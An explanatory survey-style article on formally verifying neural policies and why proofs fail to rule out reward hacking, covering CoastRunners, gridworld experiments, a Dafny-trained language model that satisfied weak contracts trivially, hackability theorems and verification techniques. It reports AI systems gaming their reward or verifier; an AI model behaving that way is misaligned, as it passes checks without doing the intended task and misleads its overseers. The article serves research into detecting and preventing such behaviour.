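# Formal verification of neural policies and its limits against reward hacking

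## Neural policies, rewards and what a proof about them says

A neural policy is a trained network that takes in what an agent observes and outputs an action, or a probability for each available action. Formal verification means proving, with mathematics that a computer can check, that a system always meets a precisely stated requirement. Engineers have long used it on compilers and cryptographic code, and researchers now apply it to trained networks. They would like to use it to rule out reward hacking, which *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) defines as a policy raising the reward it trains on while the true objective falls. Older work often uses the name specification gaming.

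The standard example of reward hacking is an agent that OpenAI trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners, described in *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Most people think the goal of the game is to finish the race quickly, but the score comes from hitting targets along the route. OpenAI assumed that an agent with a high score would also finish the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

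Ruling out the agent's circling in the lagoon would have required a proof that the boat finishes the race, and finishing does not count toward the score. A proof that the agent scores well would have succeeded despite the circling. So, quite possibly, would a proof that small disturbances in the screen image never change its steering, since a boat can circle steadily.

### Policies, environments and returns

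Researchers usually describe an agent's situation as a Markov decision process. This consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state after each action, a reward $R(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a distribution over starting states. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced a set of small test environments in this form, including a simplified grid version of the boat race. The boat moves left, right, up or down on a small circular track. It gets 3 points each time it drives onto an arrow tile in the clockwise direction and loses 1 point per step. An episode lasts at most 100 steps.

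A policy $\pi$ maps each state to an action. Running it produces a trajectory, the sequence $s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots$ of states and actions. Each action changes what the policy observes next, and the policy and its environment running together in this way form the closed loop. The return is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory, usually with a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Its expected value is

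$$J_R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big] = \sum_{s,a} d_\pi(s,a)\,R(s,a).$$

Here $d_\pi(s,a)$ is the visit count, the expected discounted number of times that $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$. Very different visit counts can give the same return.

The gridworld boat race has this problem. A boat that steps back and forth on one arrow tile enters it every second step, so over 100 steps it earns $50 \times 3 - 100 = 50$ points (ignoring the discount). Leike and colleagues note that driving laps earns the same, so they keep a second score, hidden from the agent, that tracks the boat's net clockwise progress round the track. This hidden score stands for the true reward, which measures what the designers want, and the points for arrow tiles are the proxy reward, which training optimises. A boat that drives laps scores well on both, while one that steps back and forth earns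 the full proxy reward but makes no net progress.

Many neural policies are ReLU networks, which alternate weighted sums with the function $\max(0,z)$. For example, a toy steering rule could take the boat's sideways distance $x$ from the centre of the channel and output $f(x) = \max(0,x) - \max(0,x-1)$. When $x$ is below 0, both ReLUs are off, so the output is 0. Between 0 and 1, only the first is on, so the output is $x$. Above 1, both are on, so the output is $x-(x-1)=1$. Each combination of on and off is called a network path, or activation pattern, and corresponds to one route through the branches of an ordinary program. On each path the network is affine (linear plus a constant), which makes it easy to reason about. The whole network is harder to reason about because $n$ ReLUs allow up to $2^n$ paths.

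A language model that reads the grid as text and answers with a move is also a neural policy. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested several in the boat race, with 50-step episodes and no description of the objective. GPT-5-mini fell into a loop between two cells and had an average hidden score of 12.66, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking drove laps and averaged 48.42. The loop was a poor hack, since Qwen3 also earned more of the visible reward, 24.07 against 9.43. In the episode the paper prints, GPT-5-mini settled into its loop only after step 36. Çağatan and Zhao read the loop as exploitation and found that extra inference effort did not bring GPT-5-mini close to Qwen3's performance. However, the prompt gave so little information that confusion is hard to rule out.

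### The form of a guarantee

Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, survey the attempts to verify learned robot controllers and bring them under one pattern. For this policy $\pi$, in this environment model $M$, from every starting state in this set $I$, every trajectory has this property $\varphi$:

$$\forall s_0 \in I,\ \ \forall \tau \in \mathrm{Traj}(\pi, M, s_0):\ \ \tau \models \varphi.$$

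The environment model is the mathematical description of the world that the proof assumes. The property is usually a formula in temporal logic, which adds words such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. "Always outside region U" is a typical safety property. For CoastRunners, one might try "eventually finishes the race". That rules out a boat that circles for ever, but not one that circles for ten minutes and then finishes. Signal temporal logic, a variant with explicit time intervals, can express "finishes within three minutes".

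Many tools prove a property of only one decision at a time. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) gives the example of a robot with an obstacle straight ahead, where the network must not choose "forward" for any sensor reading within some bound of the true one. Such a proof needs no environment model, so it takes far less computation, but it doesn't cover what happens after that decision. As Marzari and colleagues point out, a policy can be robust at every step and still end up somewhere unsafe because small errors build up over a long run.

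A proof covers every trajectory the formula describes, including those nobody thought of, while a test covers only the trajectories that somebody ran. Engineers can also search for a violation, which is known as falsification. One bad trajectory refutes the property, but failing to find one establishes nothing about the trajectories that weren't tried. A statistical estimate limits how likely a violation is. If the starting states are drawn at random from a stated distribution, then with confidence $1-\delta$ the chance that a trajectory breaks the property is at most $\varepsilon$. This still allows rare disasters, and the bound is no longer guaranteed if the distribution changes.

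A verification tool is a program that tries to prove or refute a property of a network. It is sound if every property it reports as proved holds, and complete if it proves every true property, given enough time. Tools often give up completeness to gain speed, but an unsound tool's results are not proofs.

Tools usually do this by over-approximation, which means computing a set that contains every possible output and perhaps some impossible ones. Suppose that $x$ lies between 0 and 2 in the toy steering rule. Then $\max(0,x)$ lies in $[0,2]$ and $\max(0,x-1)$ in $[0,1]$, so a tool that tracks only these ranges concludes that the output lies in $[-1,2]$. The real range is $[0,1]$, but the tool doesn't account for both terms depending on the same $x$. Its range is narrow enough to prove that the output never exceeds 3, but not that it never exceeds 1.5, which is also true. Checking the network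 paths one by one would prove this, and with two ReLUs it takes almost no computation.

### Where a guarantee parts from what the designers wanted

Even a flawless proof is only about $\pi$, $M$, $I$ and $\varphi$. Someone who deploys the policy cares about a machine in the world, which can differ from what the proof describes in three ways.

A proof may not apply to the network that runs, because someone may have retrained the network or rounded its weights to fit a cheaper chip after the proof was done. The agent's own actions can also stop a proof from describing its behaviour. In the whisky-and-gold environment of Leike and colleagues, the agent gets 50 points for reaching a gold coin and 5 more if it drinks a flask of whisky on the way. Drinking raises its exploration rate to 0.9, so it then moves mostly at random. A proof that the trained network heads straight for the gold would still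 hold, but the network would no longer choose most of the agent's moves.

The environment may also differ from the model used in the proof. Another of their environments has a bridge over a lake of lava, and the test layout shifts the bridge by one cell. A proof that the agent stays out of the lava in the training layout does not cover the test layout. Marzari and colleagues list this among the field's open problems, because most methods assume that the dynamics are known or well approximated, while real systems face disturbances and changing conditions. Some reward hacking falls outside a proof for the same reason. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes hacks that exploit a flawed score from hacks that exploit bugs or omissions in the learning environment. If the model in the proof omits a bug, the guarantee does not cover any trajectory that uses it.

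Finally, the property proved may differ from the one intended. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) gives an example without a neural network. It comes from synthesis, in which a program constructs a strategy that is correct by design. A robot in a six-cell maze must keep visiting two corners. Another robot shares the maze, and the specification assumes that it also keeps visiting two corners of its own, so it will always move out of the way eventually. The formula is an implication: if the other robot keeps reaching its corners, then ours keeps reaching its own. An existing synthesis tool, slugs, returned a strategy in which our robot waits for the other to pass, moves onto one of the other's corners and stays there for ever. The other robot can then no longer keep reaching both its corners, so the "if" part is false and the implication is true.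 The strategy is therefore provably correct, even though our robot stops visiting its own corners.

Majumdar and colleagues fixed this by requiring that the other robot always have some way to reach its corners. No tool could have derived that requirement from the original formula. A person had to see that the behaviour was wrong and work out what the specification lacked.

### Why a proof of the written objective certifies the hack

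The robot in the maze met the written requirement in full, and *AI Finds A Way* observes that reward hacking in general often consists of optimising the objective exactly as specified. A verifier can therefore correctly certify a policy that hacks its reward. If the property for the gridworld boat race is "the proxy return is at least 50", a sound and complete tool will certify the boat that steps back and forth on one tile, because that boat satisfies the property. This holds even if the engineer has a perfect model of the track and is certain that the analysed network is the one that runs. Closing the other two gaps does not prevent the hack, because it does not depend on them.

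Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, saw this happen with real proofs. He trained a language model to write programs in Dafny, a programming language whose verifier automatically tries to prove that a program meets its written contract. Dafny served as the checker, scoring the model's output to supply its training reward. The average reward on validation tasks rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581. Tan then inspected the five validation tasks whose outputs the system had logged. In one, named Cowbell Packing, the contract required only a result of at least zero, so the model's program set the result to zero, and Dafny proved it correct. In another, the contract contained a helper function that already computed the answer, and the model called it. Nobody knows how much of the rise came from proofs like these, because Tan inspected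 only those five tasks and programs that compiled but failed the proof also earned partial credit. Even a few cases are enough for the argument, since every step of the proofs was valid.

Reward hacking is still possible when a model writes the contract itself. *SpecRL* (2026), which trains models to write specifications for existing code, gives zero reward to contracts that require nothing, such as "ensures true". Without this rule, an empty contract that passes can score higher than a serious attempt that fails.

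Trained policies can earn nearly the same proxy return while behaving very differently, as Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026) show in *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*. They trained ten small networks on the gridworld boat race, using the true reward, and all ten learned to drive laps. They then changed each network's weights in small steps that hardly affected an estimate of the proxy return, while making its behaviour as different as possible from the original. Three of the ten networks ended up oscillating on a single arrow tile and making no net progress. Because the search deliberately sought different behaviour, this result does not estimate how often ordinary training produces hacks. The method also preserves the return only approximately. Still, a proof about proxy return would not distinguish the network at the start of such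 a search from the one at the end.

A proof helps against reward hacking only if its property requires something the designers left out of the reward. For the gridworld boat, one such property is "net clockwise progress over the episode is at least 80 tiles". The property "never re-enters a tile it has just left" would catch the known exploit, but a boat could also satisfy it by pushing against a wall for the whole episode, without making progress. A shield, which replaces any action that would break a stated rule, has the same limit because someone still has to write that rule.

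Designers who can write the right property can sometimes use it as the reward, and then they should fix the reward. But an agent has to be able to learn from the reward, and "finished the race" gives a beginner almost no signal. DeepMind (2020) explains that in CoastRunners the targets acted as a shaping reward, an extra reward for intermediate steps, and changed the optimal policy to going in circles. Designers can train on a helpful but exploitable reward and then verify the outcome they actually want. This looks like the most promising use of a proof here, and it requires that they can write the outcome down.

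Proving that a policy is safe does not prove that its reward is safe to optimise. The guarantee above is about the trajectories of one fixed policy $\pi$. If an engineer proves that a particular network drives laps, the result holds for those weights, and another training run on the same reward may produce a boat that oscillates. Calling the reward safe to optimise means claiming that no policy that training might reach gains on the proxy while losing on the true reward. Skalse and colleagues turned that claim into a formal definition in 2022, and *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) builds on it.

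Some results about rewards don't involve a network. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that a shaping reward of the form $F(s,a,s') = \gamma\phi(s') - \phi(s)$, where $\phi$ assigns a number to each state, leaves the optimal policy unchanged for any $\phi$. With $\gamma = 1$, this form stops the boat from exploiting the tiles, because stepping off a tile loses exactly what stepping onto it earned. The arrow tiles instead give 3 points for entering and take nothing back for leaving. But the theorem is about optimal policies, and a trained network is seldom optimal.

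## Theorems on when a proxy reward or an imperfect model can be exploited

The formal definition of a reward that is safe to optimise comes from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call two rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$ hackable on a set of policies $\Pi$ if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi'),$$

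where $J_i$ is the expected return under $R_i$. If there is no such pair, the rewards are unhackable, and raising the proxy return can never lower the true return. The definition doesn't mention how training moves through the set. Skalse and colleagues left this out on purpose, because researchers understand the optimisation of deep networks poorly and its results vary a lot from run to run.

Ties don't count as a reversal. In the gridworld boat race, driving laps and stepping back and forth on one tile both earn 50 points, so those two policies alone do not make the points hackable. But a boat that drives laps and wastes two of its 100 steps enters one fewer arrow tile and earns 47 points, while making about 98 tiles of progress. The oscillating boat earns a higher proxy reward than this boat but makes no progress, so the points are hackable.

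### The cleaning robot

Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Its policy is a vector of three zeros and ones, such as $[1,0,1]$ for cleaning the attic and the kitchen. A reward vector gives each room a value, and the return is the inner product of the policy and reward vectors. The owner cares about all rooms equally, so the true reward is $[1,1,1]$.

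If the owner rewards only the attic, with the proxy $[1,0,0]$, cleaning the attic alone earns a proxy return of 1 and cleaning the other two rooms earns 0. The true returns are 1 and 2, so this proxy is hackable. The proxy $[1,1,0]$, which rewards the attic and bedroom but not the kitchen, is unhackable. The robot can raise its proxy return only by cleaning at least one more of those two rooms, which adds at least 1 to the true return. Skipping the kitchen loses at most 1, so the true return cannot fall.

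Rounding the values can be just as risky as leaving rooms out. If the true values are $[1,1.5,2]$, the proxy $[1,1,1]$ is safe, because any two rooms are worth more than any one. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the same proxy ranks the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone, although their true value is only 2.5. Skalse and colleagues found no simple rule for which details a designer may drop, so the designer has to check that the proxy and the true values never rank two sets of rooms in opposite orders.

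The safety of $[1,1,0]$ depends on all eight of these policies being deterministic. A robot that always cleans just the attic has a proxy return of 1 and a true return of 1. One that cleans the attic and kitchen with probability 0.9, and otherwise does nothing, has a proxy return of 0.9 and a true return of 1.8. Allowing such random policies makes the proxy hackable, because the robot can give up a small part of the proxy return, instead of a whole room, in exchange for a much larger gain from cleaning a room the proxy doesn't reward.

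### Why no interesting proxy is safe for all policies

In a general environment, the visit counts $d_\pi$ replace the list of cleaned rooms. The return is again an inner product, $J_R(\pi) = \langle R, d_\pi\rangle$, so each policy is a point in a space with one coordinate for each state-action pair, and each reward gives a direction in that space. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai et al., 2023) describes the visit counts of all policies as filling a convex polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces, whose corners come from deterministic policies.

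A reward is trivial on a set of policies if every policy in the set gets the same return. Two rewards are equivalent if they put the policies in the same order. Trivial rewards and equivalent rewards are always unhackable, so the question is whether any others are.

The proof is easiest for non-stationary policies, which may use the history of the run as well as the current state. Take two non-trivial rewards that are unhackable on the set of all such policies. Some policy $\pi^*$ must be best under both. If none were, a best policy for $R_1$ and a best policy for $R_2$ would each beat the other on its own reward, which would make the rewards hackable. In the same way, some policy $\pi_\perp$ must be worst under both. Now let $\pi_\lambda$ toss a biased coin at the start, then follow $\pi^*$ for the whole run with probability $\lambda$ and $\pi_\perp$ otherwise. Its return is

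$$J_i(\pi_\lambda) = \lambda J_i(\pi^*) + (1-\lambda)J_i(\pi_\perp),$$

which rises steadily from the worst value to the best as $\lambda$ goes from 0 to 1. So for any policy $\pi$ there is exactly one $\alpha$ with $J_1(\pi)=J_1(\pi_\alpha)$ and exactly one $\beta$ with $J_2(\pi)=J_2(\pi_\beta)$. Suppose $\alpha<\beta$, and let $\mu$ lie halfway between them. Then $\pi_\mu$ beats $\pi$ under $R_1$ and loses to it under $R_2$, which contradicts unhackability. The case $\alpha>\beta$ fails in the same way, so $\alpha=\beta$ for every policy. Both rewards therefore order the policies by the same number, which makes them equivalent.

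A stationary policy sees only the current state, so it can't toss a coin once and remember the result. A robot in a hallway that tosses once to choose between "always left" and "always right" ends up at one end, while a robot that tosses again at every step wanders. Theorem 1 of Skalse and colleagues covers stationary policies with a different argument. It states that if a policy set contains an open set, any two rewards that are unhackable and non-trivial on the policy set are equivalent on it. A set is open here if, for each policy in it, it also contains every policy whose action probabilities differ by small enough amounts, in any combination of states.

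The extended version of *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) gives the full proof. Policies in an open set take every action with positive probability, since otherwise a small change would push some probability below zero. They therefore reach every state, and their visit counts determine them completely, so small changes to the policy can move the visit counts in every direction the environment allows. For any policy in the set, the visit counts that give the same return under $R_1$ form a flat surface through that policy's visit counts, and so do those that give the same return under $R_2$. If the two surfaces differ, some direction raises the return under $R_1$ and lowers it under $R_2$. A small step in that direction gives a second policy in the set, so the rewards are hackable. If the surfaces coincide at one policy, they coincide everywhere, because returns are linear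 in the visit counts. The two rewards then agree on which policies have equal returns, and since they are assumed to be unhackable, they also rank the policies in the same order.

Different rewards can be equivalent. Multiplying a reward by a positive constant keeps the order of policies, and so does adding a shaping term of the form that Ng and colleagues studied. With discounting and no time limit, such a term shifts the return of every policy by the same amount, so the order stays the same even among policies far from optimal. A designer can add such a term to help the learner without making the reward hackable, but leaving out something that changes the order of policies is never safe in this sense.

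### Near-optimal and nearly deterministic policies

Theorem 1 still applies under two restrictions that Skalse and colleagues considered for excluding the kind of bad or erratic policies that a competent training run might be expected to avoid. One keeps only policies whose return is within some $\varepsilon > 0$ of the best. The other keeps only policies that favour one action in each state with probability at least $\delta$, for some $\delta < 1$. Both restricted sets still contain open sets, as the theorem requires.

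If there are two actions and the favoured one must have probability at least 0.99, a policy that gives it 0.995 in every state stays in the set when each of these probabilities changes by up to 0.005 in either direction. For near-optimal policies, the equivalent example is an optimal policy with a little random action mixed in. Returns change continuously with the action probabilities, so if the noise is small enough, the mixture and all policies sufficiently close to it are within $\varepsilon$ of the best return. In a later summary, *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, Skalse adds that the policies sufficiently close to a given base policy also form such a set.

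Starting from a trusted policy therefore doesn't make a proxy unhackable, even if training changes the policy only slightly. But the theorem doesn't establish how much true return is lost. A policy that has changed only slightly can lose only a little, and methods that limit optimisation rely on this.

### Finite policy sets and a correction

Finite sets of policies contain no open sets, and Skalse and colleagues proved a more hopeful result for them, Theorem 2. The proof gradually changes any reward $R_1$ into $-R_1$, which reverses every comparison between policies. The returns change continuously along the way, so each comparison becomes a tie before it reverses. $R_2$ is the reward at the first such tie. It gives equal returns to at least two policies that $R_1$ ranks differently but reverses none of $R_1$'s comparisons, so the two rewards are unhackable but not equivalent.

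One worked example uses an environment with two states, 0 and 1, where action 0 leads to state 0 and action 1 to state 1. A run starts in either state with equal probability, and $\gamma = 0.5$. The reward for actions 0 and 1 is 0 and 3 in state 0, and 2 and 1 in state 1. The four deterministic policies then have returns of 1, 1, 3 and 5. This reward is a safe proxy for any reward that ranks one of the two tied policies above the other and otherwise keeps the same order.

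The original theorem required only that the set contain two policies with different visit counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (May 2026) pointed out that this is not enough. If the set has only two policies, every non-trivial reward ranks one above the other. A second non-trivial reward either ranks them the same way, which makes the two rewards equivalent, or reverses them, which makes the two rewards hackable. The same happens with more policies if their visit counts all lie on one line, because the sign of a single number then determines every comparison. As the reward changes from $R_1$ to $-R_1$, the first tie is between all the policies, so the reward at that point is trivial.

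The corrected theorem adds the condition that the visit counts are not collinear. For any finite policy set that meets this condition and any $R_1$, there is a non-trivial $R_2$ that is unhackable with respect to $R_1$ but not equivalent to $R_1$. The original proof then works, since the path from $R_1$ to $-R_1$ can avoid the trivial rewards. Most policy sets meet the condition, and it does not affect Theorem 1.

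Even when corrected, Theorem 2 is of little practical help. In a summary, Skalse explains that it essentially perturbs the reward slightly to get one that is almost the same on the finite set of policies, and calls it "unlikely to be very helpful in practice". The construction also starts from the true reward, which the designer couldn't write down. And although the deterministic policies in a finite environment form a finite set, many training methods pass through stochastic policies outside that set before reaching a deterministic one.

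### Imperfect environment models

Engineers often train a policy in a simulator, or prove something about it in a mathematical model, and then run it in the real environment. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* applies the same definition to this case. It keeps the reward fixed and compares two transition models, $T$ and $T'$, which give the probability of each next state. They are exploitable on a policy set if it contains $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

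$$J_T(\pi) > J_T(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{T'}(\pi') > J_{T'}(\pi).$$

If $T$ is reality and $T'$ the simulator, someone who chooses between these policies by their simulated returns will pick the worse one.

The proof of Theorem 1 does not carry over, because the return is linear in the reward but not in the transition probabilities, so the paper compares gradients instead. The gradient of the return at a policy is the direction in which small changes to the action probabilities raise the return fastest. If the two models' gradients point in different directions somewhere in an open set of policies, some small change raises one return and lowers the other, and the policies before and after that change form an exploiting pair. If the gradients point the same way throughout the open set, the two models must rank all policies the same way. This is because the return is a ratio of polynomials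 in the action probabilities, so agreement on a small region extends to the whole space.

So on any policy set that contains an open set, every pair of models that is neither trivial nor equivalent is exploitable. As with rewards, the near-optimal policies form such a set, and so do the nearly deterministic policies. The argument also yields Theorem 1 as a special case.

Restricting attention to a finite policy set guarantees less for transition models than for rewards. The paper gives a task with two states where action 0 earns 1 point in state 0 and action 1 earns 1 point in state 1. The policy set contains one policy that always picks the rewarded action, one that never does, and one that always plays action 0. Under every transition model, the first gets the maximum return, the second gets zero, and the third falls in between. All models are therefore equivalent on this set, so it has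 no pair of the kind that Theorem 2 guarantees for rewards. The paper describes this as exploitation persisting on finite sets, which is too strong for this example because no model can rank these policies incorrectly. The example shows only that interesting unexploitable pairs are not guaranteed to exist for every finite set. Whether some simple condition would restore that guarantee is an open question.

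### The safe horizon

Since exact agreement is so hard to get, the paper also defines a weaker requirement. Two models are $\varepsilon$-exploitable if some pair of policies comes out in opposite orders and both gaps are larger than $\varepsilon$. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let $\delta$ be the largest total variation distance between the models' next-state distributions over all states and actions. A distance of 0.01 means that the probabilities of any event at the next step differ by at most one percentage point. The safe horizon is then

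$$H(\varepsilon,\delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

The effective horizon $h = 1/(1-\gamma)$ is roughly the number of steps that matter under discounting. If $h$ is at most $H$, the models are not $\varepsilon$-exploitable on any policy set.

The formula rests on a bound that Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, proved for a single policy run in two models. After each step, at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of the probability that the two runs still share remains shared, so after $t$ steps the overlap is at least $(1-\delta)^t$. Adding up the discounted rewards gives

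$$|J_T(\pi)-J_{T'}(\pi)| \le B = h - \frac{h}{1+(h-1)\delta}.$$

If two policies are ranked oppositely with both gaps above $\varepsilon$, the errors on the two policies must add up to more than $2\varepsilon$. Each error is at most $B$, so this cannot happen when $B \le \varepsilon$. Solving $B = \varepsilon$ for $h$ gives the safe horizon.

With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the safe horizon is $(2+\sqrt{400})/2 = 11$ steps, or a discount factor of about 0.91. With $\delta = 0.0001$ it is 101 steps, so a model a hundred times more accurate allows a horizon only about nine times as long. For a discount factor of 0.99, the largest possible return is 100, and a model with $\delta = 0.01$ gives $B \approx 50$, compared with 99 under the older simulation lemma. The model could then rank two policies in the wrong order even if their returns differ by up to half of the maximum. Reducing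 $B$ to 5 would require a $\delta$ of about 0.0005.

The bound can't be tightened using $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ alone, because the paper constructs a pair of models that reaches it exactly. For many models, though, the gap is smaller than the bound. For two exploitable pairs with $\gamma = 0.9$, where returns can't exceed 10, the paper computed actual gaps of 0.66 and 4.35, compared with bounds of 8.79 and 8.52.

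A bigger problem for reward hacking is that $\delta$ is a maximum over all states and actions. For example, a simulator might be perfect except for one bug that lets a robot pass through a wall when it pushes into a certain corner. The simulated outcome there never happens in reality, so $\delta = 1$ and the safe horizon shrinks to $1+\varepsilon$, which is two steps when $\varepsilon = 1$. Measuring the simulator's average accuracy would not reveal the problem, because a policy trained in the simulator may learn to push into that corner.

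### How much the theorems cover

Both sets of theorems assume finitely many states and actions. Many neural policies take continuous sensor values as input, and neither paper extends its results to such policies. Even in a finite environment, Theorem 1 may not apply to the policies that a particular network can represent. The theorem needs an open set of policies, in which behaviour can change slightly and independently in every state. A network with 10,000 weights can't do this in an environment with a million states, because each weight affects its behaviour in many states. Skalse and colleagues show that some infinite policy sets without open subsets allow unhackable pairs and others don't, and they leave the general case unsolved. So the theorem doesn't settle whether a proxy is safe for a small network in a large environment, although nothing suggests that limited capacity would make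 it safe.

The definition is also very strict, because it counts any reversal, however small and in either direction. If some elaborate behaviour would score badly on the proxy but very well on the true reward, the pair is hackable, even though training on the proxy would hardly ever find that behaviour. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a dishwashing agent that could solve climate change. They suggest weighting each reversal by how likely training is to encounter it, but this would require assumptions about training that their theorems don't make.

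Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, reject Skalse's definition as too restrictive and propose one that starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Hacking occurs if optimising the proxy gives a lower true return than the base policy had. For example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes under ordinary driving, but it may stop being one once cars are trained to maximise it. Their definition excludes the negated true reward, which counts as hackable under Skalse's although nobody would choose it as a proxy. But their definition needs a base policy whose true return is an acceptable standard, and a new task may not have one.

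A hackable reward does not always lead to hacking. Karwowski and colleagues generated many small environments, including grids, trees and random transition tables. For each, they drew a true reward at random and blended it with another random reward to make proxies at various distances from it. As they optimised each proxy harder, the true return rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of the experiments. By Theorem 1, a non-trivial proxy is hackable unless it orders all policies exactly as the true reward does, so hackable proxies were presumably far more common than that. The polytope helps to explain the gap, because training moves the policy towards the corner that is best for the proxy, and the true return need not fall along the way.

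*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) considers a family of output distributions controlled by one number, the strength of optimisation. It proves that, under general conditions that include a bounded true reward, the true reward either moves in one direction as this strength increases or changes direction exactly once. The paper calls this theorem "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", but the theorem also allows for the case where stronger optimisation always increases the true reward.

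### Why a single policy can still be verified

Hackability is a relation between two policies, so the theorems don't rule out proving something about a single policy. This could be a proof that a particular trained boat makes at least 80 tiles of progress, even if it learned from a badly hackable reward. Skalse and colleagues recommend using learned rewards to obtain a policy in a safe and controlled setting, then validating it before deployment.

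*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves, under its assumptions, that the proxy is not hackable on the set containing only a reference policy and the policy that is optimal for the current proxy. This means the proxy does not rank those two policies in the wrong order, but the proof does not cover any other policy.

The theorems do matter if training resumes after verification. Suppose an engineer verifies a policy that gives every action a nonzero probability, then continues to optimise a non-trivial proxy that isn't equivalent to the true reward. By the argument behind Theorem 1, there are policies arbitrarily close to the verified one with a higher proxy return and a lower true return. Training may not move towards them, but the old proof doesn't rule that out, so the engineer has to verify the new weights.

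An imperfect environment model weakens a proof about a fixed policy by a calculable amount. If a tool proves that the policy's true return is at least $v$ in the model, Lobel and Parr's bound guarantees at least $v - B$ in reality. For safety properties, the overlap argument shows that if the policy never enters region U in the model, the probability that the real system is in U at step $t$ is at most $1-(1-\delta)^t$. With $\delta = 0.001$, this is about 10 percent at step 100.

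## Proofs about a single decision of the network

The simplest proofs about a fixed policy cover one decision at a time. They show that no input $x$ in a set $X$ gives an output $f(x)$ in an unsafe set $Y$. For the robot with an obstacle ahead, $X$ might contain every sensor reading within 0.05 of the measured one, and $Y$ every output in which "forward" has the highest score.

A verification tool can search $X$ for an input that violates the property, or it can compute an over-approximation of the network's possible outputs on $X$. If the over-approximation does not overlap $Y$, the property holds. If it lies inside $Y$, every input in $X$ violates the property. If it partly overlaps $Y$, the result is inconclusive, because there may be no input in $X$ that produces an output in the overlap.

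### Bounds, exact encodings and splitting

For example, the network $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ computes the absolute value of $x$. Its output never exceeds 1 for inputs in $[-1,1]$, so it satisfies the property $y \le 1.5$ on that interval.

Interval bound propagation tracks only ranges, as in the earlier toy steering example. Both $x$ and $-x$ lie in $[-1,1]$, so each ReLU's output lies in $[0,1]$ and their sum lies in $[0,2]$. That range includes values above 1.5, so the method fails to prove the bound of 1.5.

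Splitting the input range at 0 fixes this. For $x$ in $[0,1]$, the second ReLU outputs 0, so $y$ lies in $[0,1]$. For $x$ in $[-1,0]$, the first ReLU outputs 0, and $y$ again lies in $[0,1]$. The two halves cover every input, so the property holds.

Linear relaxation needs no split here, because it keeps track of how each ReLU depends on the input. If a ReLU's input $z$ lies between $l<0$ and $u>0$, its graph is a bent line that never rises above the straight line joining its end points:

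$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) \le \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}.$$

With $l=-1$ and $u=1$, this gives $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) \le (x+1)/2$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x) \le (1-x)/2$. In the sum, $x$ cancels and leaves $y \le 1$.

Any line $\alpha z$ with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 bounds the ReLU $\max(0,z)$ from below, but the choice of $\alpha$ affects how tight the bound on the output is. For example, the toy steering rule $\max(0,x)-\max(0,x-1)$, with $x$ in $[0,2]$, never exceeds 1. Bounding the subtracted ReLU from below with $\alpha=0$ shows only that the output is at most 2, while $\alpha=1$ gives the exact bound, $x-(x-1)=1$. Tools therefore search for slopes that give tight bounds.

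Linear relaxation still loses information. At $x=0$ the absolute-value network outputs 0, but the relaxation allows any value up to 1. This does no harm in such a small network, but the bounds on any further layers would be computed from this loose bound, and the looseness tends to grow with depth.

Mixed-integer programming describes each ReLU exactly. For $v=\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ it adds a variable $\delta$, which must be 0 or 1, and four constraints:

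$$v\ge 0,\qquad v\ge z,\qquad v\le u\delta,\qquad v\le z-l(1-\delta).$$

The constraints force $v=z$ when $\delta=1$ and $v=0$ when $\delta=0$. A solver then looks for values that satisfy all the constraints together with $y>1.5$. There are none, which proves the property. If the solver lets $\delta$ take fractional values, adding the last two constraints gives $2v\le z+1$ in this example, which is the upper line of the linear relaxation again. Solvers use this relaxation to rule out many cases without trying each one.

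Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) combines a search over logical cases with a procedure for arithmetic. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents an SMT tool for ReLU networks built on the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. The tool treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables, temporarily allows their values to violate the ReLU function, and corrects these violations one at a time.

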